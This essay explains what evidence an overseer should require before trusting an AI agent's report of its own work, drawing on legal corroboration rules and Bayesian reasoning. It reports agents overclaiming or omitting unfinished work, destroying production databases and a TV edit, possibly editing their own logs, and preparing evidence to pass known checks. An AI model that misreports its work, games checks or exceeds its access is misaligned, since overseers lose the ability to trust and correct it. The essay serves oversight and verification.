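# What corroboration to require before trusting an AI agent's report of its own actions

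## What an agent reports and who writes each record

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model plans, reasons and uses tools to carry out tasks in the real world. This is roughly the definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain databases. When an agent stops work, it sends its overseer a final report on what it did and what resulted. The overseer is the person, team or automated system that decides whether to accept the work, and it often has little other evidence. Many courts have faced the same difficulty with confessions and lone witnesses, and have asked for corroboration, which is evidence from another source that makes a statement more likely to be true.

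Suppose a company asks an agent to run a migration on its customer database. A migration changes the database's structure, usually with a script that adds, splits or removes columns in its tables. The agent later reports: "I backed up the database, ran the migration, all tests pass, and I touched no other tables." The company must decide whether to release the new version to its customers. The report contains four claims, and evidence that would settle one may be useless for another.

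### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are operations that other software performs at its request, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database. *How tool use works*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the exchange. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. When the model selects a tool, it outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The developer's software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then chooses its next step. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search.

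In the database example, the model might request a command that copies the database into a file. The database software does the copying, or fails to, and its output comes back as the result. Both the request and the output appear in the same conversation, but the model writes only the request.

The software that manages this exchange is the harness. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an "agent" means the harness and the model working together. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes its cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model decides what each step requires and may chain dozens of actions. It can run any command its user could run from the same terminal, subject to the permission rules the user has set.

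The run ends when the model writes a message without a tool request. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that runs a test suite, gets three failures, edits the code, runs the tests again and closes with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The harness delivers that text with the cost of the run. The message is accurate in this example, but no step in the basic loop compares it with the test output, so the harness would have delivered an inaccurate one in the same way.

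### The records a run leaves

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's work: the plan it stated, the log of the tool calls it made, and its report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness logs the calls as they happen. An overseer may also be able to examine the model's reasoning and the changed state of the world.

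| Record | Who writes it | When | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent | Before and between actions | Yes, it can revise the plan as it works |
| Reasoning trace | The model, though a second model may write the readable version | Before a message or tool call | It chooses the words, but normally has no means of editing them later |
| Tool-use log | The harness, from the model's requests and the tools' results | As each call happens | Yes, if it can write to the place where the log lies |
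| Final report | The agent | After the last tool call | Yes, every word is its own |
| State of the world | Databases, file systems and other services | During the run and after it | Yes, since changing it is the task |

A stated plan can be a sentence of prose or a structured task list that the agent keeps through a tool. A plan to back up a database is not evidence that the backup happened, but an overseer can compare the plan with the log and investigate any planned step that has no matching tool call.

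The reasoning trace, also called chain-of-thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. In the migration run, it might include a doubt about whether the backup finished, which the report then leaves out. Overseers seldom see this text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace to customers. Customers who ask for the reasoning get a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic's current models return no readable reasoning by default. An encrypted copy travels with the conversation so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI doesn't return its models' reasoning text either. A trace quoted as evidence from these services is therefore a paraphrase at best.

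The tool-use log records an agent's tool calls and their results. Together with the agent's messages and reasoning trace, it forms the transcript. The harness writes the log, but the model chooses the content of every request, and a command can print whatever text the model put into it. A line reading "backup complete" is some evidence of a backup if the backup program printed it, but not if the agent simply told the computer to display those words. An overseer therefore has to read the request along with the result.

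Whether the agent could also tamper with the file depends on where it is stored. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory. Anthropic warns that only the operating system's file permissions protect that file, so an agent running with its user's permissions could in principle edit or delete its own log, unless a permission rule or a sandbox (a barrier around the program) prevents it. The user can also switch the transcript off. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that its coding agent, Codex, also keeps its history and logs in a folder in the home directory. However, OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox that typically limits the agent to the project folder it is working in, so by default the log should be out of the agent's reach. Anthropic also lets a company have the harness copy transcripts to a separate store, though the harness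 still writes them to the local disk first.

Some records of an agent's actions contain more detail than others. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, documentation from an open-source monitoring project, compares the local transcript with the event data that Claude Code can export to a company's monitoring systems. The transcript holds tool inputs and results almost in full, while the exported events omit tool inputs by default and redact the user's and the agent's messages. A company that kept only the exported events might know that the agent ran a command at 14:05 but not which one.

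The agent writes its final report from whatever remains in its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. On a long run, the harness makes room by replacing older messages with a summary. *Compaction*, a page in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists other methods, including removing tool results and reasoning from the history. By the time the agent writes "I backed up the database", the output of the backup command may no longer be in its context window. A false sentence in a report can therefore come from a summary that left out details, as well as from something like a lie.

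An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a separate agent with its own conversation. As Anthropic explains, only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent, which may condense it further for the user. If a subagent took the backup, the main agent's statement about it is second-hand. The harness keeps the subagent's tool calls in a separate transcript, so an overseer who opens only the main transcript won't find the backup command.

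The remaining evidence is the state of the world after the run. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Inspecting the outcome without using the agent's account is called an end-state check. Customers and other programs also write to the database, so the agent may not have caused a difference found after the run. Unless someone recorded the state before the run, a row the agent deleted also looks the same as one that never existed.

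### Types of claim and how to check them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort the statements in agents' reports into action claims, non-action claims and outcome claims. An action claim is a statement that the agent did a particular thing. If it names a file or a command, a simple program can search the log for a matching entry, and a single match gives the claim considerable support. The log supports a non-action claim, such as "I did not change the configuration", only if no entry touches the named target. The overseer needs the whole log to check this, because a missing stretch could contain an entry that refutes the claim.

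An outcome claim is a statement about the resulting state, such as "the bug is fixed". A log of actions cannot confirm it directly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that an overseer should look for the action that verified the outcome, such as a passing test run for "all tests pass". If the agent edited the code after the last test run, the passing result applies to an older version.

The cost of a check depends on who or what can carry it out. Anthropic describes automatic checks by ordinary code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle. A rule that searches for one backup command will miss a backup that the agent made with another. Human experts can handle such variations, but they are slower and much more expensive. Neither code nor experts can confirm some statements. If the agent had added that it reviewed the migration script carefully, the log could show that the script's text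 reached the model, but no outside record would show whether the review was careful. Nor would one show whether the agent deleted something by accident.

Reports also differ in how they treat unfinished work, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) supplies useful terms for these differences. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, whatever the agent intended. If the agent never made a backup, "I backed up the database" is an overclaim. A report that doesn't mention the missing backup is an omission, and "I made no backup because the disk was full" is an admission. Checking a report claim by claim will never expose an omission, because there is no claim to check. To find one, the overseer has to work out from the task what the report should have covered.

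Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent then reported, in translation, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Such a message needs checking even though inventing a failure would make an agent look less competent. It contains an outcome claim (the database is gone) and an action claim (the agent destroyed it), and either could be wrong. An agent could send the same message after losing its connection to a healthy database. A team that responded by restoring last night's backup would then erase a day of real orders.

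### The database report, claim by claim

"I backed up the database" is both an action claim and an outcome claim, because it implies that a usable copy exists. The log can show that the backup command ran without an error, and checking the disk can confirm that a file of plausible size exists. Only restoring the copy on a spare machine shows that it works, and that may take hours for a large database. If the claim is false, the error can go unnoticed until the company needs the copy. Claude Code can undo an agent's edits to files, but Anthropic cautions that it cannot undo changes to databases and other remote systems. In the incident Antipov describes, backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped the show's finished season, destroying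 months of work.

"Ran the migration" is the easiest of the four to check. The command should appear in the log, and anyone with access to the database can see whether the new columns exist. If the claim is false, the new version of the software will probably fail soon after release, when it queries the missing columns. The company then has an outage and goes back to the old version. A migration that stopped halfway does more harm because it leaves some records in the old structure and others in the new.

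"All tests pass" is an outcome claim, and another machine can usually check it by running the tests again, which takes only some computing time. If the claim is false, defective code reaches customers, and the damage could be anything from a misplaced label to customers being charged twice. Even if it is true, it may prove less than the overseer thinks, because the tests may have run against a small practice database, or none of them may exercise the columns that changed.

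"I touched no other tables" is the non-action claim and the hardest to support. The log may show only that the agent ran a script, so the overseer must read the script as well. Even that may not be enough, because deleting records from one table can automatically delete records in others that refer to it, even if no command names those tables. The firmest check is to compare every table with a copy from before the run. A genuine backup would work if the comparison allows for changes customers made in the meantime, so how well anyone can test this fourth claim depends on whether the first is true. If the fourth is false, there may be no immediate failure. If somebody notices missing records two months later, Claude Code will already have deleted the transcript under its default limit of 30 days, and restoring the old copy would erase two months of legitimate business records.

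For each of the four claims, the company has to decide what evidence it should have before acting and which source that evidence should come from. Requiring every check for every run would use up much of the time that the agent saved. Accepting the sentence as it stands takes no extra time, but causes problems when one of the claims is false.

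## What courts require before accepting a confession or a lone witness

Juries in criminal trials can usually give evidence whatever weight they think it deserves. Corroboration rules limit this by forbidding a conviction on certain kinds of evidence, however convincing, unless other evidence supports it. American courts apply these rules mainly to confessions. Other versions cover witnesses who took part in the crime and lone accusers in treason and perjury cases, and Scotland requires corroboration for almost every crime. The rules differ on what the supporting evidence must show, and a company has to decide the same thing when it wants support for an AI agent's claim, "I backed up the database."

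### Proof that a crime took place

Under the corpus delicti ("body of the crime") rule, a prosecutor needs evidence beyond the defendant's confession to show that somebody committed the crime. In a homicide case, the prosecutor must show a death and some sign that a criminal act caused it. The confession can then prove who did it without further support. The rule is meant to prevent convictions for crimes that never happened. Many early cases concerned killings aboard ships, where often nobody could produce a body, according to a concurrence in *People of the State of Michigan v. Lantz Howard Washington* (Viviano, 2024).

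In *State of Maine v. James Peters*, Chief Justice Stanfill (2026) explains that Maine prosecutors need only enough evidence besides a confession to support a "substantial belief" that someone committed the crime. That standard is close to what police need for an arrest, and lower than "more likely than not". A jury had convicted Peters of endangering an elderly woman in his care. The court upheld the verdict because testimony about her condition and his role met the standard without counting anything Peters had told the police.

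The rule does not protect a person who confesses to a real crime that somebody else committed, as Chief Justice Bender (2013) pointed out for the Colorado Supreme Court in *People v. LaRosa*. It is also hard to apply to conspiracy and attempt, which may cause no identifiable injury.

### The payment and the services in Opper

In December 1954, the US Supreme Court gave the federal courts a different rule in *Smith v. United States*. Smith was accused of tax evasion, which leaves no body or broken window, and nobody can show that it occurred without identifying the taxpayer. Because of this, the Court allowed prosecutors to corroborate the confession itself and then use it to prove the crime. Lawyers call this the trustworthiness rule.

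On the same day, Justice Reed (1954) applied the rule to a case of improper payment in *Opper v. United States*. Opper supplied goggles for Air Force survival kits. Hollifield, an Air Force employee, helped decide whether such goods met the specifications. In January 1951 the Air Force rejected Opper's goggles. Hollifield arranged a meeting with the engineer responsible and argued for accepting them, and a memorandum with his initials contained the same reasons. The Air Force reconsidered and recommended the goggles on February 3.

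Opper later told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 in April and another $200 afterwards. He called the money a loan and denied asking for any favour. To convict him of inducing a federal employee to take outside pay, the government had to prove both that he paid Hollifield and that Hollifield provided services.

For the payment, the government had three records: a call from Hollifield's home in Dayton to Opper in Chicago on April 13, a return air ticket to Chicago in Hollifield's name for April 14, and a $1,000 cheque, dated April 13, which Opper cashed on April 16. None of them showed money changing hands, but they matched Opper's story. He said that Hollifield telephoned, came to his office on Saturday the 14th and received cash that Opper had kept at home and replaced on Monday by cashing the cheque. Reed held that the government needed "substantial independent evidence" tending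 to show that the statement was trustworthy, and that the three records were enough for a jury to infer that the payment was real.

The same records were not evidence that Hollifield had done anything for the money, and Opper had not admitted that Hollifield had. Support for one part of the accusation could not replace proof of another, so the government had to prove the services entirely by other evidence. It did so by showing Hollifield's efforts to get the goggles accepted.

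Reed was less strict about the details of the payments, though. His opinion cites no record of the additional $200, yet the Court upheld the conviction concerning it. Under the trustworthiness rule, once outside records have confirmed part of a statement, courts can also credit details that nobody has checked.

### Excuses, and statements made before the crime

Opper's account was exculpatory, meaning he gave it to clear himself of blame, but Reed ruled that the payment he admitted in it still needed corroboration. The government had argued that exculpatory statements need none, because a person who denies guilt hasn't given in to pressure to confess. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence, also excluded them from the rule. Reed reasoned that a suspect explaining himself to investigators can distort the facts as easily as one who confesses.

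This holding limits how prosecutors can use a defendant's excuse. It does not require a defendant to corroborate his own claim of innocence, so Opper never had to prove that the money was a loan.

Reed also had to deal with *Warszower v. United States*, a 1941 case in which the only proof that a statement was false came from contrary things the defendant had said before the alleged crime. The Supreme Court had let a jury decide on that evidence alone, because earlier statements have "none of the inherent weaknesses" of admissions made afterwards, and Reed kept that distinction. Warszower had no accusation to answer when he made his earlier statements, whereas Opper was speaking to the FBI about conduct that might send him to prison.

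### Which rule American courts use now

Federal courts still apply the trustworthiness rule, although its legal basis has become odd. Thumma and Brodman (2024) point out in *On "Vague Latin Phrases" and Criminal Confessions* that the Federal Rules of Evidence, adopted in 1975, omit the requirement from a key provision on confessions.

Colorado abandoned the corpus delicti rule in *LaRosa*. LaRosa had told his wife, his mother, his pastor, a police dispatcher and an officer that he had sexually assaulted his young daughter. She could not remember it, and there were no eyewitnesses and no physical evidence. Visitor logs showed only that he had been to the recreation centre he named. At trial he said he had been exhausted and had confessed to fictitious events. In place of the old rule, the court listed three kinds of support for a confession: facts that confirm details in it, facts that establish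 the crime, and the circumstances in which the person confessed. The circumstances are the weakest corroboration of the three because they are not separate from the confession. LaRosa had no fair warning of the change, so the court did not apply the new rule to him, and he was acquitted.

Tennessee made the same change in 2014. In South Dakota, Justice Zinter (2015) adopted trustworthiness as an alternative way to corroborate an admission. Other states have refused. Stanfill lists Texas and Massachusetts among those with the traditional rule, and Maine kept its own version in August 2026. A Minnesota statute forbids conviction on a confession alone, as the Minnesota Supreme Court explains in *State of Minnesota v. Nicholas Lee Hill* (2025). The court held in that case that the independent evidence need not cover each element of the offence, according to Casemine's *A Uniform Corpus Delicti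 Standard for Attempt and Completed Crimes*.

Michigan's 2024 decision kept the corpus delicti rule but confined it to full confessions. The defendant was charged with possessing body armour after a conviction for a violent felony. On a recorded call from jail, he told his mother that he had worn a bulletproof vest, but he did not mention his conviction, which was the other element of the crime. The court concluded that he had made an admission, not a confession, so his statement needed no corroboration. In federal court, *Opper* would have favoured requiring corroboration, because it applies that requirement even to an admission of a single essential element. Justice Welch joined the Michigan opinion but doubted that its result served the rule's purpose. A suspect is unlikely to volunteer that he is a felon, and his statement about the vest could be false whether or not he does.

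In *State v. Garrison*, decided on August 25, 2026, a Washington appeals court required a close match between a defendant's statement and the evidence supporting it. The law firm Blair Kim Moeller's *What a Confession Cannot Do on Its Own in a Washington Case* (2026) describes the decision. A jury had convicted a man of delivering drugs, and the only evidence of delivery was what he had told police about a purchase. Searchers had found scales, baggies and a large quantity of fentanyl. The state argued that he must have been manufacturing drugs and so supplying them. But he had never mentioned manufacturing, and the court held that the items did not corroborate what he had said and ordered the charge permanently dismissed.

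### Why a speaker cannot corroborate herself

Vicki Aten was looking after a four-month-old girl who died during the night. The pathologist gave the cause as sudden infant death syndrome, but said that an autopsy could not distinguish it from suffocation. Over the next two weeks, Aten told a doctor, the child's mother, sheriff's deputies and a social worker that she had smothered the baby. Her accounts differed: she mentioned a pillow to the mother, but told the deputies that she hadn't used one and that the baby was still breathing when she left her. The trial judge found Aten guilty of manslaughter.

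The question on appeal was whether her other words and acts could count as independent evidence. Judge Wiggins, writing for Washington's Court of Appeals in 1995, held that none of her statements could, including her neutral description on the morning of the death. A person who wrongly thinks she is guilty may express that belief in everything she says about the event, whether to the police or to a friend, so using one such statement to corroborate another would defeat the purpose of requiring corroboration.

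The state also pointed out that Aten had given away possessions, arranged care for her children and entered hospital with depression. Wiggins replied that these acts showed only that she felt responsible, and that guilt and depression are common after a sudden infant death. The acts and the confessions came from the same state of mind.

The state's Supreme Court agreed the following year. Justice Smith (1996), in *State v. Aten*, added that the remaining evidence was consistent with both a natural and a criminal death, and so could not establish a crime. Similarly, if a backup program prints the same log line whether the copy is complete or damaged, an overseer cannot use that line to tell which it is.

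### Accomplices, traitors and perjurers

An accomplice who testifies against a former partner may be hoping for a lighter sentence. He can also lie more convincingly than most witnesses, because he knows how the crime happened. A burglar can describe the broken window and the stolen silver truthfully, then say his neighbour helped him when it was really his brother. Finding the broken window confirms most of what he said, but it isn't evidence that the neighbour was involved.

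In *R v Baskerville* (1916), England's Court of Criminal Appeal held that an accomplice's testimony is corroborated only by independent testimony that connects the accused with the crime. That testimony must confirm, in some material detail, both that the crime took place and that the accused committed it. English judges had to warn juries about uncorroborated accomplice testimony until Parliament ended the requirement in 1994. California still requires other evidence connecting the defendant with the offence, and doesn't let one accomplice corroborate another. Minnesota has a similar statute, which Justice Gaïtas read in *State v. Steeprock* as covering only statements under oath. Federal courts allow a jury to convict on an accomplice's word alone.

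The US Constitution allows a treason conviction only on the testimony of two witnesses to the same overt act or on a confession in open court. Its drafters knew that governments had used treason charges against political opponents. The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Cramer v. United States* (1945). It reversed Cramer's conviction because the federal agents who saw him drinking and talking with German saboteurs saw nothing that showed he had helped them.

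To prove perjury, the prosecution needs a second witness or other evidence that supports the first, because a lone witness's oath would only contradict the oath of the accused. England keeps this requirement in the Perjury Act 1911, and US federal courts apply it under the general perjury statute. In 1970, Congress created a separate offence of lying in court proceedings that does not have this requirement.

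### Scotland's two sources for each crucial fact

Scottish law goes furthest, requiring the prosecution to support each crucial fact with evidence from two independent sources. The crucial facts are that the crime happened and that the accused committed it. The second source can be another eyewitness or circumstantial evidence, such as an injury or a fingerprint. The rule reflects a general distrust of convicting anyone on one person's word, whether or not that person has a motive to lie.

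Crimes committed in private are hard to prove when the law requires corroboration. *Moorov v HM Advocate* (1930) partly solved this problem. Several women accused their employer, a Glasgow shopkeeper, of assaulting them on separate occasions, and for many of the incidents the only witness was the woman herself. The court allowed one woman's evidence to corroborate another's if the incidents were close enough in time, character and circumstance to form a single course of conduct.

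The general rule and the Moorov doctrine both remain in force, but Scotland's High Court loosened the general rule in 2024. It held that a complainer's distressed statement to someone else soon after the event can corroborate her later testimony. This is in tension with *Aten*, because both accounts come from the same person. The argument for the ruling is that a spontaneous reaction is itself evidence of the event, not just an earlier version of the testimony.

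### When the feared error is a false claim of success

Most of these rules protect a defendant from a false statement of guilt, whether his own or an accomplice's, but a company reading an agent's final report usually worries about a false claim that the work succeeded. Courts offer little direct guidance on this, since a defendant who denies wrongdoing can leave the prosecution to prove otherwise. A doctrine is useful to an overseer only if the reason behind it still holds when the statement makes the speaker look good.

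The bar on self-corroboration easily passes this test, because Wiggins's reasoning depends on the statements' shared origin, regardless of what they claim. Suppose an agent misreads an error message and marks the backup as complete. The mistake can then appear in its task list, its progress messages, its final report and its answer to "are you sure?" The agent may even delete an older copy to free disk space. The tool-use log would show a real deletion but, as with Aten's packing, this shows only that the agent acted as though a backup existed.

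The accomplice is probably the closest legal counterpart to an agent reporting success. He benefits if people accept his account, and he knows many true details. An agent that ran a migration can name every new column correctly and then claim a backup it never made. Checking the column names would corroborate the migration but not the backup, which is the distinction in the Baskerville test. California's rule that accomplices can't corroborate each other is also useful here. If a subagent wrongly says it made the backup, the main agent doesn't corroborate that claim by repeating it.

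*Opper* and *Garrison* also support matching evidence to particular claims. A clean test run, for example, doesn't show that other tables are untouched. The leniency over the $200 in *Opper* is more dangerous to copy. Opper had little reason to invent a further admission, because it could only hurt him. That reason for trust doesn't apply to an agent's further claim of success, which is what the overseer hopes to read. An agent's accuracy about the migration is therefore weak evidence that it made a backup.

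The corpus delicti rule is only partly suitable for agents' reports. It requires evidence that the event happened, which suits claims about outcomes, since an end-state check can show whether a backup exists. It does not require evidence of who was responsible, but this matters less than it does in court because a working backup is equally useful whoever made it. The rule's low standard of proof is unsuitable, because a Maine prosecutor who meets the "substantial belief" standard must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while an overseer who accepts a report on one slight sign may have no later chance to catch a mistake.

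When an agent reports its own failure, as with the destroyed database Antipov describes, the original rule applies with little change. It would require proof of the loss, but the agent's report would be enough to establish who caused it, a gap Bender criticised.

Reed's ruling on exculpatory statements shows how to divide a mixed statement. "I skipped two failing tests because they had nothing to do with the migration" contains an admission and a justification. The log can confirm that the agent skipped the tests, but someone has to read them to judge whether they were irrelevant. The ruling is not authority for distrusting good news, because Reed never required Opper to support his excuse.

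The *Warszower* distinction is useful within limits. An agent that counts the rows in a table before a migration does so before it has any result to explain, so its count is worth comparing with a later one, though it can still be wrong. A plan made at the same time does not qualify, because Warszower's earlier statements described existing facts, not intentions.

The treason rule transfers poorly to AI agents. Counting witnesses makes sense when each of them saw the act separately, but two copies of one model reading the same transcript did not. *Moorov* doesn't help to confirm success either, because ten reports of success from one agent all come from the same source. It could help to expose false reports. If three customers who have never met complain that the agent claimed to have made backups when it hadn't, their complaints support one another.

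When corroboration is missing, courts acquit. For an overseer, the safer response depends on what the agent reported. If nothing supports "I backed up the database", it is safer to assume that there is no backup. If nothing supports "I destroyed the database", it is safer to leave the database alone until someone has checked it.

### Fixed rules or free weighing

The main argument for a fixed rule is that people judging a confession tend to give it too much weight. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Smith* that judges, police and doctors had seen people confess falsely of their own accord, and that the average juror had no such experience. Bender likewise thought that a confession's persuasive power justified some limit on what a jury could do with it. A fixed rule also gives police a reason to look for other evidence while it still exists, because they know a confession won't be enough.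 Philosophers have defended even the older rule, arguing in *Exhuming the body of the corpus delicti rule* (2007) that it serves an admirable social purpose.

Justice Coats, dissenting in *LaRosa*, would have let the jury weigh all the evidence together. Colorado had decided decades earlier that no class of admissible evidence is insufficient on its face, and Coats saw no reason to single out confessions. Other safeguards now deal with coerced confessions, and Coats thought the new trustworthiness standard too open-ended to do much good. Justice Boyle, dissenting in the 1996 Michigan case *People v McMahan*, wanted to replace the corpus delicti rule with the trustworthiness rule. She noted that the federal judge Learned Hand had doubted in 1918 whether corpus delicti had any real "necessity in justice".

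*LaRosa* is a strong argument against rigid corroboration rules. Five people heard LaRosa confess, yet he went free because the alleged crime was of a kind that may leave no trace. Bender observed that corpus delicti most often has this effect when the victim is too young to testify, and corroboration rules have also done wider harm. But if the jury had been free to weigh the evidence without such a rule, it would have had little to consider besides LaRosa's confession and his retraction.

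An overseer is in some ways like the inexperienced juror. A person who approves forty agent reports a day reads fluent accounts and rarely learns which were false. That favours fixed rules requiring corroboration for claims that are common and easy to check, such as "all tests pass". It is a poor argument for extending those rules to claims that can't be checked, such as "I reviewed the script carefully", because the company would have to reject all of them, true or false.

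A court usually has to rely on whatever evidence a crime left, but a company knows before the migration starts which claims it will want to check, so it can copy the tables or count their rows in advance. A fixed rule is much less likely to produce a case like *LaRosa* if the people who set it also make sure the evidence will exist.

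## How much a second source adds, in probabilities

Corroboration rules require some supporting evidence but don't measure how much it adds. We can use probability theory to measure this and to explain why a second check can add far less than the first, even when both are equally accurate.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Let A be the claim that an agent finished its work, and E the agent's statement that it did. Bayes' rule gives the probability of A once the overseer has read E:

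P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". The same formula with "not A" in place of A gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = (P(E | A) / P(E | not A)) × (P(A) / P(not A))

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

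In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files. They ran 1,140 reviews, of which 366 were complete, meaning that the agent opened at least part of every file. Before reading any report, an overseer should give a run a 32% chance of being complete, or odds of 366/774 = 0.47. Agents claimed a complete review in 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 53%. If they also claim one in every complete run, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.53, or about 1.9. This raises the odds to 0.89 and the probability to 47%, so an overseer who accepted every such claim would be wrong slightly more often than right.

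The assumption about complete runs is generous to the agents. If agents claimed completeness in only 80% of complete runs, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the probability 42%. The starting odds matter too. For an agent that finishes 90% of its runs, a claim with the same likelihood ratio of 1.9 would raise the probability of completeness to 94%, but most of that confidence would come from the agent's record rather than its report.

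### Two checks with shared errors

Suppose the overseer has two AI models check each claim of completeness. Each model passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a pass from either has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Starting from the 47% above, one pass raises the probability of completeness to 81%.

How much a second pass adds depends on whether the two sources are independent, meaning that their errors do not share a cause and neither source influenced the other. If they are independent, then once it is known whether the claim is true, the result of one check does not help predict the result of the other. The likelihood ratios can therefore be multiplied, so two passes with a ratio of 4.75 each have a combined ratio of about 22.6 (4.75 × 4.75).

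If the errors share a cause, a correlation r can describe their overlap, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always occur together. The probability that both models pass a false claim is then 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.04 + 0.16r. If the same correlation holds for true claims, the probability that both pass a true claim is 0.9025 + 0.0475r.

| Error correlation r | Both pass a true claim | Both pass a false claim | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of completeness, starting from 47% |
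|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 4% | 22.6 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 12% | 7.7 | 87% |
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 81% |

The last column assumes that the models' error rates are the same for runs with and without a claim of completeness. At r = 1, the second check adds nothing. At r = 0.5, it multiplies the odds by only 1.6, compared with 4.75 if the overseer ran it alone.

But a disagreement between the two models is equally strong evidence at any correlation r below 1. The probability that one given model passes a claim and the other rejects it is 0.0475(1 − r) if the claim is true and 0.16(1 − r) if it is false. The factor (1 − r) cancels, so a split verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 and cuts the probability of completeness from 47% to 21%. Correlation only makes splits rarer. Independent models would split this way on 16% of false claims, and models with r = 0.5 on 8%. A company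 that uses similar models as checkers should therefore take an objection from one of them seriously, but give less weight to their agreement.

### When agreement between witnesses raises probability

Philosophers have studied this problem through witnesses who tell the same story. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement among fairly unreliable witnesses can make their story highly probable, because each false witness could have told a huge number of other stories. He thought each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independent witnesses could establish a story by agreeing on it even if they had no credibility at all.

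The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the philosopher Erik Olsson's proof that Lewis was right, under the standard definition of independence. A report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any number of independent reports like it leaves the odds unchanged. But ten independent reports with a likelihood ratio of only 2 each multiply the odds by 1,024.

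Michael Huemer, who had published a similar proof, later rejected the definitions behind it. He proposed a looser definition of independence, under which agreement between individually worthless witnesses can provide some evidence. Olsson objects that this gives up a definition that has proved useful across philosophy and computer science. Duddy (2013) avoids the proof's conclusion in a different way, showing in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the proof does not apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details.

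Such details matter because they are hard to match by accident. Philosophers have debated a related thesis that the less probable a story was beforehand, the more probable it becomes once two witnesses agree on it. The thesis is often attributed to L. Jonathan Cohen, though philosophers dispute whether he meant this. It is false if likelihood ratios are fixed, since lower starting odds then give lower final odds, but it can be true if false witnesses have many stories to choose from. Suppose each of two witnesses has a 10% chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise names a suspect at random. With 10 equally likely suspects, one accusation raises the named person's probability of guilt from 10% to 19%, and a matching one raises it to 33%. With 100 suspects, it rises from 1% to 11% and then to 60%. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*,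 discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

An overseer can use the same effect by asking questions whose answers are hard to guess. "Is the backup complete?" has two possible answers, so two careless checkers will often agree. If the overseer instead asks each of them to restore the backup and count its rows, and both report 4,812,337, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. They may have copied the number if it was in the agent's final report, so the overseer should not show them the report until they have counted.

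*The corroboration paradox* (2013) analyses how two pieces of evidence that each support a claim may support it no better together than either does alone if they are not independent. However, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, found that people consistently give corroborating reports too little weight.

### Why a coherent account can still be false

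The statements in an agent's final report do not corroborate each other just because they fit together well. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, treat coherence as raising confidence when the information comes from independent and partially reliable sources, a condition that the sentences of one agent's report do not meet. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of a well-composed novel, which may be far more coherent than reality.

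An explanation can make a report more coherent but less likely to be true. The statements that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly fit together badly. Adding that Tweety is a penguin makes the set more coherent, but all three statements together are less likely to be true than the first two, because there is one more that could be false. Bovens and Olsson answered that the comparison should also take into account who reported what. If a separate witness reports that Tweety is a penguin, the larger set can become more probable than the smaller one. When an agent reports an alarming error message and then explains why it was harmless, both statements come from the agent, so the explanation adds coherence but no second witness.

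Bovens and Hartmann proved that, however coherence is measured, a more coherent set of statements can be less probable than a less coherent one, even when the sources are independent and equally credible. They found two sets of three statements for which the more probable set changes as the sources become more reliable.

### When the agent knows which check is coming

The figures so far assume that false claims are honest mistakes, which a check catches or misses by chance. But an agent that knows what the overseer will check can prepare the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

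Suppose an agent prepares the evidence behind one in five of its false claims so well that they pass checks as often as true ones. A check that would otherwise pass 20% of false claims now passes 35%, and its likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to 2.7. Two such checks that err independently when the agent makes honest mistakes have a joint likelihood ratio of 4.2 instead of 22.6, because the agent's preparation can cause both to err on the same claim. More checks of the same kind can never raise the ratio above 5, since a fifth of the false claims pass all of them as often as true claims do.

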